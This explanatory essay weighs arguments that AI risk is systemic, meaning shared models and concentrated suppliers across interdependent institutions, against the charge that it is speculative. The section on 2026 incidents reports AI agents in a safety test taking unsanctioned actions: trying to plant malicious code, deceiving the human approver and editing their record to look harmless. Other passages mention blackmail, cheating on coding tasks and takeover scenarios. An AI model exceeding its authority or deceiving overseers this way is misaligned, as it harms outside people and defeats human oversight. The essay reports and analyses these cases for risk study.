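# Why AI risk is often argued to be systemic rather than speculative

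## The argument and the dispute it answers

The best-known warning about artificial intelligence (AI) is that a superintelligent machine, one that outperforms people at almost every mental task, could slip out of human control and destroy humanity. Critics call this speculation because nobody has built such a machine. Other writers think this dispute misses much of the danger. Banks, power companies and governments depend on one another, and many of them now buy AI from the same few suppliers. This arrangement could break down without any machine becoming superintelligent. These writers call the risk systemic, meaning that it threatens a whole system and not just one of its parts.

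The dispute over whether AI risk is speculative reached a wide audience in September 2026. According to Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), some current and former employees of the AI developer Anthropic said they believed there was a real risk of an AI disaster wiping out the human race, and the coverage that followed drew attention to "P(doom)", shorthand for the probability of such an outcome. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) had already dismissed the idea as "a speculative hypothesis amplified by a speculative financial bubble", and Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* had called extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely.

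Financial regulators, meanwhile, were worried about disruption that could hit many firms at once. Andrew Bailey chairs the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries created after the 2008 crisis to watch for risks that could spread across borders. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) reports that Bailey wrote to G20 ministers in August asking financial institutions and technology providers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". In November the foreword to the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warned that firms and public authorities rely heavily on a few outside providers. Model capability matters to Bailey, because his immediate concern was cyberattack and better models find software flaws faster, but he was writing about models that already exist.

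### Four premises

The systemic argument has four numbered premises, the last of which is also its conclusion:

1. Institutions that depend on one another are adopting AI.
2. Systems made up of such institutions can fail in ways that tests of single components do not show.
3. People have already observed the mechanisms of such failure.
4. Therefore serious risk from AI does not depend on a superintelligent machine.

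Writers fill in this outline differently, depending on which mechanism worries them. Some focus on interacting institutions, where trouble can spread from one to another, as when a payment system goes down and shops that did nothing wrong cannot sell. Others focus on correlated failures, where many users can go wrong at the same moment without affecting one another, because they rely on the same model or on models that behave alike. Others focus on concentrated control, where the mistakes and decisions of a few organisations reach everyone who depends on them, including people with no other supplier.

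*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) similarly separates the danger of everyone using one model from the danger of several models failing together, and treats AI's integration into finance, law enforcement and government as a further source of weakness.

### What institutions are adopting

A bank that "adopts AI" relies on a supply chain with roughly four layers. The first is chips, the specialised processors that do the calculating. The second is cloud computing, in which a few companies fill data centres with those chips and rent out the capacity over the internet. The third is general-purpose models, which run on that capacity and which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as able to perform a wide variety of tasks. Developing one from scratch that matches the leading models costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The fourth is applications, the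 layer most people see. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of Microsoft's Copilot assistant in Office, Google's Gemini model in its search engine, and Zoom's assistant that summarises meetings.

A wide choice of AI applications does not guarantee a wide choice of the models or cloud providers they depend on. A bank might buy its fraud detector and its customer chatbot from two unrelated firms and find that both run on the same model, or on different models in the same cloud.

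Weistroffer (2026) examined the extent of AI adoption in *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry*, and EconoTimes summarised the results in *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). About 20 per cent of enterprises in the European Union used at least one AI technology in 2025, some 6.5 percentage points more than the year before. Banks and asset managers increasingly use AI to score credit, detect fraud and manage portfolios, and relying on the same technology can expose them to shared risks even when they use it for different jobs. Users also appear to be handing over more of the work. Automation made up 39 per cent of task-oriented conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai in August 2025, up from 27 per cent that January.

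The 20 per cent figure is not enough by itself to establish premise 1, which requires dependence on AI as well as use. The figure counts a firm that drafts emails with a chatbot alongside a bank that lets a model help decide who gets a loan. Cecchetti and colleagues describe a hypothetical case of dependence in which an AI system that governs an energy grid or a telecoms network fails, digital payments and trading platforms stop, and a technical fault becomes a financial crisis. The links in this scenario are ordinary, since payments already need electricity and a network whether or not AI manages either.

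### Why testing the parts is not enough

Premise 2 rests partly on elementary probability. Two events are independent if the occurrence of one makes the other neither more nor less likely. The chance of both is then the product of their separate chances:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

The chance of rolling a pair of ones with two fair dice is 1/6 × 1/6, or 1/36. Two events are positively correlated if the chance of both happening is greater than the product of their separate chances.

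A simple example has ten banks, each relying on a die that is rolled every round, where a one means failure. If each bank rolls its own die, all ten fail together about once in 60 million rounds (6^10 = 60,466,176), but if they share one die, they all fail together once in six rounds on average. An inspector would have to watch the banks together to tell the two arrangements apart, because under both of them each bank fails in one round out of six and the average number of failures per round is about 1.7.

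Even partial sharing can make joint failure much more likely. Suppose each bank rolls its own die, except on a random tenth of rounds, when all ten use the same roll. The correlation between any two banks' failures is then only 0.1, on a scale where 0 means independence and 1 means that the failures always coincide. Yet the chance of all ten failing together is about 1 in 60, roughly a million times the chance with separate dice. A different pattern of sharing would give a different number, and real errors do not come from dice, but the inspector's problem remains.

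Testing single components is still useful. Everybody would be better off sharing one die that failed once in a thousand rolls than rolling ten separate dice that each failed once in six, at least if they cared mainly about the average. But the inspector's figure doesn't show how often failures happen together.

The banks in the example don't interact, but real institutions do, and this is a second reason that tests of individual components can mislead. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that the whole market sets asset prices, not any single trading algorithm, so harm can arise while every system works as its designers intended. An algorithm that sells when prices fall may be prudent for its owner, but a thousand such algorithms can push the price down further, with each sale prompting more selling.

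Nagaraj (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, applies this to AI agents, systems that take consequential actions rather than only make predictions. Nagaraj argues that once many interacting agents run on one underlying model, the main concern becomes the risk of the whole population rather than that of any single deployment. Nagaraj shows mathematically what follows if agents share a model and respond to one another, but leaves open how strongly they do so in actual markets.

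There is also some empirical support, though it is less direct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds an "evaluation gap" in which a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict its usefulness or risk in the real world. This finding is about single systems, but if tests of one model miss things about that model, they are unlikely to reveal much about thousands of copies at work in different firms.

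### From observed mechanisms to serious risk

Premise 3 is the direct reply to the charge of speculation, and probably the premise on which a critic should press hardest. Cecchetti and colleagues trace systemic risk in finance to five sources:

- liquidity mismatches, where a firm owes money at short notice but holds assets that take time to sell
- common exposures, where many firms would lose from the same event
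- interconnectedness
- lack of substitutes for a supplier or service
- leverage, or investing with borrowed money

All five mechanisms have a record in finance that predates AI. The further claim that AI makes them worse is mostly an inference from features such as speed, similar models and few providers. The premise therefore has strong support on how systems fail, but weaker support on how much AI adds.

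Specialists who accept the mechanisms still disagree about how much alarm they justify. Cecchetti and colleagues think regulators' existing tools, with some recalibration, are likely enough to keep the financial system resilient, though they caution that future AI developments may call for a wholly new approach. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) objects that regulators designed their tools for system-wide financial risk around human failure, whereas AI agents may cause failures by interacting with one another.

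The conclusion in premise 4 is narrower than it may sound. A reader could accept every step and still either find extinction by a rogue machine far-fetched or fear superintelligence. The Noema essay treats such extinction as far-fetched and gives priority to preventing harm from technology that exists or soon will. "Serious" also does not mean "catastrophic". Banking crises are serious, and societies have come through many of them.

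### Accident, misuse and structure

Much of this reasoning goes back to *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a short article in the online publication Lawfare. In it, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed that analysts usually sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse is the unethical use of AI, most clearly when it is malicious, as when someone fakes a video to cause political disruption. In an accident, the system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes.

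Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories, misuse and accidents, direct attention to the last step before the harm. The remedy for misuse is then to change one person's motives or access, and the remedy for an accident is a more careful engineer. They argued that in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would barely change the level of risk. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide. They called the missing view structural because it concerns the incentives and circumstances in which people act.

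Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is the outbreak of the First World War. On one prominent account, interlocking railway timetables forced European governments to mobilise fast and completely or not at all, which helped turn defensive decisions made under great uncertainty into a general war. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still debate how much the railways mattered, so the example is more useful as an illustration than as evidence.

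In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Whittlestone and a co-author argued that structure is first of all a perspective, and warned against treating it as a third category beside accident and misuse. They wrote that structural causes also lie behind many accidents and misuses. For example, a developer may release a model because publishing brings prestige, and someone else then uses it to flood the internet with misinformation. Some writers have treated structure as a separate category. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) lists accident, misuse and structural risks.

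Their example of an accident is Uber's fatal self-driving crash of 2018, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe had already used. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but that engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared an over-sensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The engineers were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. If causes mix like this, there is little point in asking what percentage of AI risk is "structural".

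The vocabulary also has drawbacks. Krueger (2023) objected, in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* and the discussion beneath it, that talk of accidents leads people to think developers need only take more care, when their incentives push them to take less. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, answered that people readily blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, whereas calling a failure "structural" suggests that nobody in particular was at fault. The Uber case gives some support to both views, because the pressures were real and particular engineers disabled the brake.

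Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), including Dafoe, later kept the concept and defined it more precisely in a Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They count a harm as structural if it arises among several people, organisations or AI systems, and if changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment (roughly, whether it pursues what its developers intend) or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it. They leave such risks out of the paper's scope, arguing that an AI developer can do little about them without new norms or institutions.

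Part of the difficulty is what economists call an externality, a cost that falls on someone who had no part in the activity that produced it. Cecchetti and colleagues give the example of vehicle pollution, which imposes a cost on everyone that neither the manufacturer nor the driver bears. A bank's choice of AI model can have a similar effect. The bank pays for the model and keeps the savings, but if its rivals already use the same one, its choice makes it slightly more likely that they will all fail together, and depositors, borrowers and taxpayers bear most of that cost. Taxes or regulation can shift such costs back to whoever creates them, but a regulator first has to work out how much each party added, which is harder for a choice of software than for exhaust fumes.

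## What it means to call an AI risk speculative

A speculative risk is one whose mechanism, or whose size, nobody has observed, so that people have to infer it from argument. Critics who call a warning about AI speculative are usually making at least one of four complaints:

- The harm would need capabilities that no AI system has shown.
- There is no record of past cases from which to estimate how often the harm occurs.
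- The conclusion rests on a long chain of premises, all of which have to be true.
- No observation could prove the warning wrong.

These complaints don't always apply together. Losing most of the world's undersea internet cables at once would have no precedent, so nobody could say how often to expect it, but it is well known that a ship's anchor can cut a cable.

### Capabilities nobody has seen

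Mohamed El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* sorts AI risks into two levels by the evidence for them. The "observable" level contains job losses, bias and the concentration of power. The "speculative" level contains a misaligned superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs a better AI, which then designs a better one still. The mathematician I. J. Good described this process in 1965, and El Louadi's table lists its current impact as "None observed".

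El Louadi argues that AI has improved smoothly, in step with the computing power people bought, and that the improvement is getting more expensive. Annual research spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. This evidence is weaker than it looks because MMLU scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so gains have to shrink as models approach the top.

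The risks also don't sort neatly under the two labels. The entry for job losses, "300M+ jobs at risk", is a projection, not a count of people out of work. The record also stops in November 2025. AI Futures Project, which expects very fast progress, points out in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI laboratories already use their own models to speed up AI research. This is a step towards a loop that runs by itself, though still some way from one.

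The 2023 Noema essay reaches a similar conclusion by considering how one species wipes out another, which it says happens through competition for resources, hunting, or changes to the environment. AI does none of these now, and it depends on people for its electricity, chips and cables. A superintelligent AI could get rid of humanity and keep running only if machines ran the whole supply chain, from mining to chip factories, and the essay predicts that each step towards such an economy will give people a "checkpoint" at which to intervene.

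This complaint seriously weakens stories in which a superintelligent machine takes over soon, but it weakens other deadly scenarios much less. The Noema essay itself warns that AI in an autonomous nuclear strike system could kill millions, and says a flawed, not very intelligent system is more likely to do so than a brilliant one. The complaint also doesn't apply to a failure that spreads because many banks bought the same existing model.

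The lack of a capability is also reassuring only until AI systems gain it. The checkpoints are meant to deal with this, but they help only if people recognise them and are willing to stop. A company with a competitor close behind may not be willing to stop.

### No record to count

Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually and under human control, as earlier technologies did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they object that there is no record from which to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. They recognise two sound ways to estimate a probability. One is to count similar past events, as an insurer does with car accidents, and the other is to calculate from a precise model, as a poker player can. Neither is possible for AI catastrophe, so the published estimates are personal judgements,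 which often differ by factors of ten or more.

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if the true risk might be zero and research could establish whether it is. The asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, was a speculative risk in this sense. It was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the matter. A 10 per cent estimate for nuclear war in the next decade doesn't fit the definition, they argue, because it mostly reflects events that have yet to unfold, and more observation is unlikely to settle it. They consider catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI causes disaster by acting against the intentions of its developer or user, "by far" the most speculative risk they discuss.

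Calling a risk speculative in this sense is no reason to ignore it. Astronomers responded to YR4 by measuring it again.

AI Futures Project replies that the distinction is incoherent. Someone who knew the whole future would put the chance of nuclear war at 0 or 100 per cent too. Without that knowledge, people disagree widely about both risks. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16 to 40 per cent. In another exchange, two groups of skilled forecasters differed by a factor of ten over the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. There has been only one nuclear conflict in 80 years to learn from. The group concedes that AI is the harder case, but says the difference is one of degree.

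That seems right about the sharp line between the two kinds of risk, but it is a weaker defense of the probability estimates. If forecasters can differ tenfold about nuclear weapons, which have existed since 1945, a government should be slow to use anyone's percentage for an AI catastrophe in a cost-benefit calculation.

The disagreement matters most when waiting is harmful. AI Futures Project recalls early March 2020, when some observers extrapolated the growth of Covid-19 cases and others objected that predicting a global pandemic still required unproven assumptions. People who waited for proof acted too late. The group admits that it could have chosen a false alarm as its example, such as the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet, and asks only that people not treat deep uncertainty as safety.

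The Noema essay warns of the opposite mistake, which it compares to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. If importance is harm multiplied by probability, an infinite harm outweighs everything else however small its probability, so evidence about the probability can't change the answer. Governments don't set priorities that way. They know that large asteroids have struck the Earth, yet they spend relatively little on stopping the next one.

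The lack of a record also weakens some systemic arguments, since there is no history of banks failing together because they shared an AI model.

Narayanan and Kapoor mostly use "systemic" in a different sense, for risks such as inequality, mass job losses in particular occupations, the decline of the free press and the concentration of power. They see precedents for such disruption in the Industrial Revolution. If AI is a normal technology, they consider these risks far more important than the catastrophic ones, though unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

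### Long chains of premises

El Louadi treats the case for extinction as a chain of three steps, from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, take up a related criticism from Nordmann, who objected to "if and then" scenarios. In these, a writer introduces something that might happen and a few sentences later works out the consequences as though it had happened.

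Simple arithmetic gives the complaint its force. Suppose that a takeover requires six things to be true:

1. AI becomes much more capable than people.
2. It pursues goals over long periods.
3. Those goals conflict with human interests.
4. Its developers fail to notice.
5. Nobody can stop it once they do notice.
6. The result is a catastrophe and not merely a setback.

A reader who finds each premise 80 per cent likely, and treats them as independent, should multiply:

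0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8^6 ≈ 0.26

So someone who found every premise convincing should still think the conclusion more likely false than true. If each of the six premises has a 50 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true falls to about 1.6 per cent.

One reply is that the premises may support one another. Multiplying the separate figures ignores this. Each premise needs a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true:

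P(all six) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × ... × P(6, given 1 to 5)

If AI did become much more capable than people, it would also be more likely to escape its developers' notice and harder to stop. If the first premise has a probability of 80 per cent, and each of the five later ones has a probability of 95 per cent once the earlier ones hold, the probability that all six hold is 0.8 × 0.95^5, or about 62 per cent. The shared cause makes the premises more likely to hold together, as the shared die did in the example of the ten banks.

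If six premises each have an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance of the conclusion can be anywhere from zero to 80 per cent. It is 80 per cent if the premises are all true together or all false together. It can be zero if they fail in different cases, because six 20 per cent chances of failure are enough to cover every case.

Another reply is that several routes may lead to the same outcome. If two independent routes each had a 26 per cent chance of leading to it, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − (1 − 0.26)^2, or about 45 per cent. With three routes it is about 60 per cent. Some of the proposed routes are gradual, with no sudden takeover. But routes to an AI catastrophe are rarely independent, since most of them begin with very capable AI. If two six-step routes share their first three premises, the chance that at least one leads to the outcome is only about 39 per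 cent.

Both replies can be misused. An advocate can keep adding routes, and a critic can make any forecast look implausible by splitting it into enough steps. A 26 per cent risk would also be enormous, far higher than passengers would accept on a flight.

The complaint applies most strongly to detailed stories of takeover. The argument for systemic risk also depends on a series of steps, but it has fewer of them and includes more than one mechanism of failure. It needs more steps when someone claims that such failures would add up to a catastrophe.

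### Claims that nothing could refute

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, direct this complaint at Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu have a stake in the matter because they founded an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They ask what the theory predicts about the weaker systems that already exist, rather than demanding to see an unfriendly superintelligence before they will believe in one. If the theory predicts nothing about existing systems, they say, nobody can test it.

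Barnett and colleagues' main example is how Yudkowsky and Soares treat good behaviour by AI models. Millions of people use these models every day and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting against humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this is poor evidence about a model's real motives, because its developers trained it to appear friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could be just as suspicious of a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison everyone, but there is no reason to think so without some specific sign of a plot.

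Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence from existing models, including blackmail in tests, cheating on coding tasks and extreme flattery. Barnett and colleagues answer that these are recognisably human failings, whereas the book predicts alien ones. This answer is not entirely fair, because if good behaviour counts against the theory, bad behaviour should count at least a little in its favour. A critic who can call every incident "human" is also hard to refute.

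Researchers also disagree about whether engineers will get more than one attempt at making powerful AI safe. Yudkowsky and Soares think safety methods can only be tested on AI too weak to take over, yet must work the first time on AI that is strong enough. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AI can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and developers can find and fix faults, as engineers did with aircraft. Observation could settle part of this disagreement. If systems in that middle period fail in ways people can see and correct, Barnett and colleagues will have been right on an important point.

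Bareis and colleagues apply the complaint much more widely. They conclude that nobody can prove or disprove the futures in this literature, only judge how plausible they are. They recommend paying more attention to the companies, infrastructure and politics that any such future would depend on.

The charge of being speculative applies most strongly to the scenario in which an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop pretending, because good behaviour today is consistent with the scenario being either true or false. It is hard to justify great confidence in a scenario that is so hard to test, though it could still be true. Narayanan and Kapoor think researchers can still make progress on it, because they can examine a model's internal workings, and testing for deception is already a standard part of safety evaluation.

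### Whether policy should wait for proof

Calling an AI risk "speculative" affects whether politicians regulate it. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he said the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Several members of Congress had urged him to reject the bill, writing that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models.

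Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that if governments require strong evidence before they act, they can end up never collecting that evidence. Companies choose what to disclose. For example, after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the product but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also much harder to measure than others. A good safety record can also mislead, as when a run of successful space shuttle launches helped engineers discount warnings before the *Challenger* disaster.

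They also compare today's calls for more evidence with those of the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s, when demands for certainty delayed regulation. The comparison is useful but selective, because it uses cases in which the warnings turned out to be right. The tobacco industry was also casting doubt on evidence that already existed, since by 1965 researchers had gathered a great deal of it showing that smoking causes cancer, whereas direct evidence about an AI takeover is scarce.

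The case for waiting is better than the tobacco comparison suggests. In a 2024 article that Casper and colleagues quote, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily. Casper and colleagues object that five of the seventeen had business affiliations that the article did not disclose. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't refute the argument, since a burdensome rule against a danger that turns out not to exist also does harm.

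Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of restricting who may build powerful models. This might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also make more products depend on fewer models, so one flaw could affect them all. They add that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They would prefer governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and keep working. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* makes the same case in response to newer fears about cyberattacks and biological threats, though it acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience.

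Casper and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by separating two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. Process regulation governs how they do it, as a rule requiring nutrition labels does. They argue that ignorance about the risks can justify delaying substantive regulation but is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner. Their 15 proposals include a register of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and compulsory reporting of serious incidents. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had adopted nine of the 15 in full and the United States one.

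The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Bommasani and co-authors also called for a registry, testing, monitoring and incident reports, although Casper and colleagues complain that the proposal gives regulators no definite role in these measures. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly support "evidence-seeking policies". The two sides still disagree about whether governments should restrict the building or release of models before the evidence arrives, and the answer depends on how much warning one expects.

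### What the 2026 incidents add

On 28 July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the test's 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the person who had to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human reviewer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

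Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. But AISI had deliberately switched off some safeguards and allowed internet access, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible by permitted means. That mistake doesn't explain all the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to finish the task properly.

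AISI could not be certain whether the agents understood that their targets were real, and its early analysis gave mixed results.

These figures are early evidence, but they don't show how often models take unsanctioned action in ordinary use. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, but AISI had made the conditions unusually permissive. The runs were also not independent, since one agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used. While reviewing four separate incidents in which its models wrongly had internet access during tests, Anthropic used Claude to check 9.2 million flagged transcripts and found no further cases as severe.

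OpenAI has reported incidents too. AISI considers its own case alongside those from OpenAI and Anthropic, and thinks they point to a shift in where harm may come from. Besides people who misuse public models, the source may be capable agents that exceed their authority during a laboratory's internal research.

Together, the incidents support several premises that critics could once call hypothetical. AI agents can cause harm that nobody asked for while pursuing an assigned task. They can also deceive people without being told to, and their training does not reliably prevent it. People looked for evidence of each premise and could have failed to find it, which weakens the claim that no observation bears on the theory.

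The later premises of the argument remain open. AISI says the agents were trying to complete their assigned task, which is different from having lasting aims of their own. People stopped the worst attempt, and AISI shut down the runs within an hour of the alert, although it admits that the margin was narrow in several cases. The incident did not show an AI that people could not bring back under control, or one improving itself without human help. A takeover is still an inference from such behaviour, because it would require models to become far more capable and human control to fail.

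## What it means to call an AI risk systemic

Economists developed the idea of systemic risk to explain how the failure of a few banks can bring down many others. Lawmakers and AI researchers have since adopted the term, but they don't all define it the same way. Some of their definitions include an AI takeover of the world, which makes it awkward to contrast "systemic" risks with "speculative" ones.

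### Definitions from finance

Philipp Hacker, Lilian Edwards and Atoosa Kasirzadeh collect the main financial definitions of systemic risk in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. In one of the most cited, Kaufman and Scott define it as the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system" rather than in its components. After the 2008 crisis, Schwarcz refined this by describing an event that sets off "a series of successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets". The EU regulation that set up the European Systemic Risk Board defines it as the risk of disruption to the financial system that could seriously harm the EU's single market and the real economy, meaning the businesses and households outside finance.

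The definitions differ on what has to happen for a risk to count as systemic. Suppose ten banks lose money on the same morning because they all rely on one faulty credit model, and none of them owes another money. Kaufman and Scott's definition applies if banking as a whole stops working. Schwarcz's fits less well, because no bank's loss caused another's. The definition in the Board's regulation applies if the disruption could do serious damage outside the banks.

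Schwarcz's definition requires a chain of failures, but firms that share an AI model can fail together without one failure causing another. A critic who insisted on that definition could accept this and still deny that the risk is systemic. Kaufman and Scott's definition is more useful here because it doesn't specify a mechanism. It does require a breakdown, so a fault that only annoys users doesn't qualify, even if it affects a million of them.

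### Where systemic risk comes from

Cecchetti and colleagues believe that their list of five sources of systemic risk in finance is complete.

Liquidity mismatch makes bank runs possible. A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and lends the money out for years. This works as long as depositors don't worry about their bank's health, and deposit insurance means they usually don't have to. But if something frightens them all into withdrawing at once, the bank can't turn its loans into cash fast enough. AI could cause a similar panic. If many investors have taken positions on a model's advice and someone finds a flaw in its code, they may all rush to sell.

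Shared exposure to a shock, such as a wave of mortgage defaults, can bring down institutions that have no dealings with one another. Cecchetti and colleagues compare this to a biological system that a single change in the climate can destroy because it lacks diversity.

Interconnected institutions can form a chain, in which each is exposed to its neighbours and losses build up as they pass along. They can also form a hub with spokes, in which many small institutions depend on one large one, as when an AI company supplies thousands of firms.

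Lack of substitutes is a danger when a critical service has very few suppliers. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update that crashed millions of Windows devices, and someone had to repair each one by hand.

Leverage makes booms and busts self-reinforcing. When prices rise, the assets that investors pledge as security are worth more, so investors can borrow more and push prices up further. When prices fall, lenders pull back and indebted investors all have to sell.

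Each source matches at least one of the three arguments about AI:

| Source | What it could look like with AI | Argument it belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidity mismatch | Investors lose faith in a widely used model and all try to sell | Interacting institutions |
| Common exposure | Many lenders' models misjudge the same kind of loan | Correlated failures |
| Interconnectedness | An AI failure at one firm stops payments that other firms were counting on | Interacting institutions, and concentrated control where one supplier is the hub |
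| Lack of substitutes | A provider goes down and its customers cannot switch | Concentrated control |
| Leverage | Automated selling lowers prices and forces indebted investors to sell too | Interacting institutions |

Concentrated control fits the financial list least well. A supplier without substitutes is dangerous in finance because it might fail, but a powerful AI company could also do harm while its technology worked perfectly. It might raise its prices, cut off a government, or quietly change how its model answers political questions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that AI can shift power between people and institutions without acting independently. The paper adds that concentration alone doesn't establish that a catastrophe will follow. Someone who predicts one has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why nobody can correct it, and financial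 theory offers little help with that explanation.

Cecchetti and colleagues also list 11 existing features of AI, among them speed, opacity and excessive trust, and ask which ones contribute to each source. They link the difficulty of monitoring AI systems to all five sources, and the small number of providers and the similarity of their models to four each. They base these links on reasoning about how each feature might work, and record only whether a link exists. They warn that a feature with two links could be more dangerous than one with four.

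### A framework made for AI

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh think that financial definitions need adapting, because AI also affects courts, elections and public debate. From definitions in finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems, they draw four dimensions of systemic risk:

- Scale and scope: the harm affects large parts of a system.
- Collective harm: the damage can exceed the sum of what individuals suffer, as when people stop trusting any source of news.
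- Irreversibility: the damage may last a long time or be permanent.
- Complexity: failures spread through connections in ways that nobody can fully predict.

They also describe four levels at which AI can create such a risk. At the single-model level, many products rely on one model, so a biased language model could distort hiring, lending and content moderation at once. At the multi-model level, separate models fail together because their developers used similar data or designs. At the model-platform level, a large platform spreads what a model produces. Their example is Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which people used to make sexual images of others without their consent. The model-institution level covers AI inside institutions such as police forces, where a system trained on biased records can send more patrols to the same neighbourhoods.

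The single-model and multi-model levels correspond closely to correlated failures, and the platform and institution levels correspond closely to interaction. No level is specific to concentrated control.

Hacker and colleagues test the framework on large-scale discrimination, AI-generated falsehoods and environmental damage, and conclude that all three can be systemic. ChatGPT once falsely linked a Norwegian man to child murder, which they consider a serious harm to him but not a systemic risk if such cases stay rare. Falsehoods become a systemic risk when there are enough of them to damage public debate or the evidence that courts rely on.

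That distinction is sensible, but the framework has no cut-off for "enough" and no clear way to classify a risk that scores high on one dimension and low on another. For example, carbon from data centres stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so the harm is lasting and affects everyone, but most of it adds to a total, as exhaust fumes do. If that counts as systemic, the term starts to mean little more than "large and hard to undo".

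### How EU law uses the word

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, ties systemic risk to the most capable models. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) quotes the Act's definition, Article 3(65), in full. Under this definition, the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the value chain, which runs from the model's developer to the companies that build products on the model.

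Because capabilities are hard to measure, the law uses the amount of computation in training as a proxy. Under Article 51, reproduced in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), regulators presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic calculations. A machine doing a trillion of them every second would need about 317,000 years to reach the threshold.

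According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a company can contest the presumption with evidence about what its model can do. The European Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. Classification, whether by presumption or designation, brings extra legal duties for the provider.

The main objection is that this definition depends on one model's abilities, when the danger may come from how many institutions rely on the model and how they affect one another. Hacker and colleagues point out that a small model embedded in critical infrastructure could fall below the threshold, while a huge model that hardly anyone uses would exceed it. They argue that defining systemic risk only by the capabilities of single models contradicts decades of finance research, which focuses on interaction.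 The threshold may also be becoming a less accurate measure of capability. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report* that developers can now improve a model's results by using more computing power when it answers, which a count of training operations leaves out.

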